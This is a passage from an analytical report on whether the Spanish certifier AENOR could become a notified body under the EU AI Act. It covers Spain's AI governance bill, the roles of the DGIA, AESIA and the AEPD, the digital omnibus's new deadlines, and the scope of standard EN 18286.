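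In its announcement, Indra also credits the project's success partly to people from Indra, Microsoft and AENOR, who worked as a "cohesive team" from the beginning. Indra doesn't explain who did what, and AENOR may have kept its assessors separate from the people who developed the scheme. Customers can decide how much this matters for a voluntary certificate, but assessors at a notified body would clearly break the Act's rules if they helped a provider design a high-risk system.

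### AENOR and AESIA

There is no known agreement or joint event between AENOR and AESIA, and no known role for AENOR in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with official guidance. AESIA has formal agreements with other organisations. BOE's *Convenio entre la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA)* (2026) sets out one with the Instituto de las Mujeres, a public body for women's equality, on supervising AI systems and protecting fundamental rights. CNMC, the competition authority, has published another.

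AENOR's nearest link to AESIA, the AI supervisor, is through Red.es, an AENOR client. AESIA's *Información Institucional* confirms that the agency belongs to the digital ministry through the secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI, as does Red.es. This link doesn't amount to a working relationship between AENOR and AESIA, still less to official backing for AENOR's certificates.

AESIA has also used the sandbox to produce a guide to conformity assessment, which is open to anyone, including AENOR and its competitors. The guide is not binding, and following it gives companies no presumption of conformity and certifiers no legal advantage in seeking designation.

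## 2025 to 2026: who designates notified bodies in Spain, and the new EU timetable

Spain's government wants the Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence (DGIA), part of the digital ministry, to designate notified bodies under the AI Act. Parliament must first pass a bill, which was in committee in August 2026. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives Spain and AENOR more time.

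### The bill so far

The government produced a first draft in March 2025. It later sent a revised version to the AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, for a compulsory opinion. AEPD (2026) described that version as an ordinary law with 37 articles. The cabinet approved the bill on 26 May 2026, and Congress published it on 12 June. *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026) has 41 articles and is now drafted as an organic law.

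That change makes the bill harder to pass. An organic law needs an absolute majority in Congress (176 of 350 votes) in a final vote on the whole text, and the governing parties don't have that many seats on their own. The bill will also lapse if parliament dissolves before passing it, and the next election is due by August 2027.

Congress gave its members until 30 June 2026 to submit amendments, though it often extends such deadlines. The last confirmed stage is with the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation, which an August 2026 Congress dossier lists as responsible. The committee can still change who becomes the notifying authority.

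### The DGIA decides, with help from ENAC

Article 4(2) of the bill names the DGIA as notifying authority, as did the version the AEPD reviewed. In that version, the DGIA would "establish" the procedures for assessing, designating and notifying bodies. Under the bill, it would also carry them out, which matches the AI Act's definition of a notifying authority.

The DGIA would assign ENAC, the accreditation body, some of the work of assessing applicants and monitoring them after notification. This makes sense because ENAC regularly inspects certifiers, while the DGIA's existing work includes drafting Spain's rules on AI. AENOR Confía would therefore have an assessor that already knows it well, but a ministry would make the decision.

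For AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, Article 4(4) keeps the notifying authorities Spain already has under each product law. AENOR might therefore deal with the DGIA for biometrics and an industrial safety authority for lifts.

The DGIA could also fine notified bodies that breach their duties. The AI Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the government writes in the preamble that its own limits follow the Act's. For a group of AENOR's size, the cap would be €15 million, about 12% of its 2025 revenue.

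The DGIA belongs to the secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI, whose head is also AESIA's president. The same official would thus preside over the agency that supervises many AI systems and oversee the directorate that designates the bodies that assess them. The Act's conflict-of-interest rule concerns a notifying authority's relations with the bodies it assesses, so this arrangement seems lawful, but the two authorities are less separate than they appear.

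### Who can act until the bill passes

Member states should have had a notifying authority since August 2025, and Spain intends to meet that duty through the bill. The digital omnibus on AI now provides a partial fallback for products. Under the adopted text on EUR-Lex, an authority already responsible for notified bodies under a Section A product law also handles combined applications under that law and the AI Act, unless the member state chooses another authority. This applies only where the product law provides for a combined application.

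Biometrics has no such fallback. Unless the government has designated an authority some other way, AENOR has nobody in Spain to apply to for a biometric designation. The government could perhaps name the DGIA by decree in the meantime. It argues in the preamble that only a law can define offences and give authorities the power to fine, but designating and notifying a certifier doesn't require that power.

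ENAC could accredit certifiers for AI Act assessments before the bill passes, because a royal decree of 2010 already makes it the national accreditation body. Such an accreditation for AENOR Confía would probably be the earliest public sign of an application.

### The data protection agency's objections

The AEPD says it will itself be a notified body, citing Article 43 of the Act, under which a market surveillance authority takes that role for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. It asked the government to write this role into the law and name the AEPD there. The AEPD says its counterpart in Luxembourg had confirmed that the national law there does so.

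The AEPD, an independent authority, also objected to being supervised and fined by the DGIA, which is part of a ministry. The AEPD's lawyers pointed out that the Act's definition of a notifying authority doesn't include a power to impose penalties, and that Article 99(1) requires member states to penalise "operators", a term that doesn't cover notified bodies. They suggested removing the DGIA's powers to supervise and penalise notified bodies, or at least exempting the independent authorities.

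The first part of this argument is weak because Article 99(4) of the Act expressly provides for fines on notified bodies, and the government cites it in Article 4(1) of the bill. The point about independence is stronger, and the government largely conceded it. Under Article 4(6) of the bill, a market surveillance authority that acts as a notified body for police, immigration or asylum systems is not subject to the DGIA's supervision or penalties. This gives the AEPD the exemption it wanted, without expressly naming the agency.

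The agency had also questioned whether it should oversee AI used to investigate and prosecute crime, since other institutions share responsibility for personal data in that field. The bill assigns biometric systems for law enforcement to the CGPJ, the council that governs Spain's judges. The table shows how the bill would divide responsibility for biometrics.

| Who uses the biometric system | Who may act as notified body | Market surveillance authority under the bill |
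|---|---|---|
| A business, to identify people remotely or sort them by sensitive traits | Any notified body with the right scope | AEPD or a regional data protection authority |
| A business, to recognise emotions | Any notified body with the right scope | AESIA |
| Immigration or asylum authorities | AEPD | AEPD |
| Police | CGPJ | CGPJ |

AENOR could compete only for the work in the first two rows. The CGPJ is a surprising choice for the last row, because an Annex VII assessment is highly technical. The CGPJ would probably need outside specialists, so a company like AENOR might get subcontracted work from it without being designated itself.

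The AEPD also objected to the government's impact assessment, which put the budgetary cost of the law at zero, partly because AESIA could help the other authorities with technical matters. The AEPD replied that the Act requires adequate staff and funds, and that AESIA's help would not cover complaints, incidents and much other work. It had estimated €3 million for a new AI department under the first draft, and put the extra cost of its new powers under the revised draft at €450,000. The Act also requires adequate resources for notifying authorities, and an underfunded DGIA could delay AENOR's application even after the law passes.

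### What AESIA could do about a certified system

The bill would make AESIA the market surveillance authority for several kinds of AI system, including those used in critical infrastructure, education, employment and most of the essential services in point 5 of Annex III, as well as emotion recognition outside policing, justice and migration. Financial supervisors would oversee AI used for credit scoring, and the insurance directorate would oversee AI used to price life and health insurance. AESIA would also cover any system the bill does not assign to another authority.

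It would also be Spain's single contact point for the Commission and other member states, run the compulsory regulatory sandbox, and forward complaints to the right authority within ten working days. AESIA would chair a committee of the market surveillance authorities, but the committee's decisions would not bind the CGPJ or independent authorities such as the AEPD. The government therefore overstates AESIA's authority when it calls the agency the "árbitro", or referee, of the system in La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026).

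None of these tasks involves designating notified bodies. AESIA's guide to conformity assessment doesn't bind those bodies, which have to judge a system against the Act itself.

AESIA could still act against a system that a notified body had approved. Suppose AENOR had certified software that reads shoppers' emotions from their faces, and shoppers complained that it was unfair to people with facial paralysis. AESIA could inspect the system and require laboratory tests, which the developer would pay for if they revealed a breach. It could order corrections, restrict the software or take it off the market, and start proceedings that might lead to a fine. In urgent cases it could take provisional measures before establishing a breach.

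If the software meets every requirement but still threatens people's health or rights, Article 8 of the text from the Congreso de los Diputados would give AESIA ten working days to alert the relevant ministries and the bodies that protect fundamental rights. They would then have ten working days to give an opinion on what to do.

AESIA could not cancel the certificate AENOR had issued or AENOR's designation. If the software no longer complied, AENOR would have to suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the DGIA would decide whether AENOR had done its job badly. The bill requires AESIA and the DGIA to cooperate, so AESIA would presumably pass on its findings. If the software identified people by their faces, the AEPD or a regional data protection authority would take AESIA's place.

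### The omnibus: more time, a smaller market

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules had been due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to AI in products from August 2027. EU lawmakers postponed them because standards were late and many countries, like Spain, had been slow to set up their authorities. The dates that matter to a certifier are now:

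- **2 December 2027:** the rules start to apply to Annex III systems, including biometrics.
- **28 January 2028:** deadline for bodies already notified under Section A product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act.
- **2 August 2028:** the rules start to apply to AI in products.

The omnibus did not postpone the articles on designation, so a certifier can apply now wherever there is an authority to receive the application.

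The main change for companies like AENOR is a combined application. Where a product law provides for it, a company can apply under that law and the AI Act together and go through a single assessment. Companies already notified under the product law can also use the procedure, applying to the authority that handles that law. The procedure is meant to speed up designation without lowering the requirements, according to a recital in Parlamento Europeo y Consejo's *Ómnibus digital sobre IA* (2026), which mentions the medical device regulations as examples of such product laws.

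AENOR may not benefit from a combined procedure soon, because its most useful notifications are for lifts and pressure equipment. The directives on both date from 2014, ten years before the AI Act, and the EU would probably have to amend them to add such a procedure. Even without those amendments, another change helps AENOR. A company designated under several Section A laws applies only once under the AI Act, and the resulting designation covers all of them.

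The January 2028 deadline is more awkward. Until then, a body notified for lifts may assess high-risk AI in lifts without a separate AI Act designation, if its authority has vetted it for the task. Parlamento Europeo y Consejo describe this in the recitals as a power lasting eighteen months. But manufacturers don't have to meet the AI requirements until August 2028, so on that reading the power would expire about six months before assessment becomes compulsory. AENOR could use it for manufacturers that want an early assessment. If it wants the compulsory work as well, it should apply by 28 January 2028, although the same recital also allows later applications.

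The omnibus took machinery out of this system by moving it from Section A to Section B, and the Commission will add AI requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028. AENOR's notification for machinery therefore no longer helps it get an AI Act designation. AENOR could still assess AI in machines as a machinery notified body, but it would need a notification under the new machinery regulation, because its list cites the old directive, which the regulation replaces in January 2027.

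Other changes reduce the demand for notified bodies:

- AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Software that merely shortens the wait for a lift would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.
- The Commission takes over the assessment of systems that the EU's AI Office supervises. These include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a large AI developer's biometric product might never reach a private notified body.
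- A developer that sells the first unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling identical units without certification, as long as the design stays the same. A developer of face recognition for shops thus has a reason to launch before December 2027. The protection may not last long in practice, because developers often retrain and update such software, and a significant change of design ends it.

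The omnibus also confirms that a manufacturer doesn't have to hire a notified body just because its product has a high-risk AI component. This supports the view of Jacobs and colleagues that AI can be high-risk even in products whose manufacturers may rely on standards instead of a notified body.

Assessing AI in a product now includes assessing the provider's quality management system and auditing it periodically, which is the kind of work AENOR knows best. The provider may combine this system with the quality system that the product law already requires.

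Notifications will also have to be more precise, because the omnibus introduces codes for types of AI and their underlying technologies, besides the codes for biometric systems and product laws. The notifying authority can combine the two kinds, so a body that understands one technology can be approved for that one alone. AENOR would have to show expertise in the technologies it wanted to assess, and general experience of auditing software companies wouldn't be enough.

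### EN 18286 covers only part of the Act

EN 18286:2026 is the European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. The EU published its reference in the Official Journal in October 2026, so a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the parts of Article 17 it covers.

EN 18286 alone does not allow a biometric provider to choose internal control. That choice depends on applying standards or common specifications for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which concern the system itself, including its data, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is in Section 3 and concerns how the company works. A developer of face recognition could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no standard to support its claim that the system is equally accurate for men and women.

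Providers who must use internal control can use the standard immediately to decide what to check in their own quality systems. It also gives notified bodies a common basis for the first half of an Annex VII assessment. AENOR could start auditing companies against the standard before being designated.

The other standards matter more for AENOR's potential income. If the EU publishes references before December 2027 for standards that cover all of Section 2, biometric providers that apply them in full can avoid notified bodies from the first day.

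### Competition for the first designations

AENOR's competitors can include certifiers from other countries. Certifiers in countries that already have national laws in place have an advantage, because they can apply while Spanish certifiers wait for the DGIA. Luxembourg has such a law, as the AEPD's enquiry showed.

Applus+, which is already a notified body for drones, and Bureau Veritas, which certifies AI management systems, are potential rivals to AENOR in Spain. This work does not show that either company intends to seek designation under the AI Act.

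A successful applicant will appear in NANDO under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its entry must include the right code, such as one for biometric systems if it wants to assess face recognition, or one for the relevant product law if it wants to assess AI in lifts.
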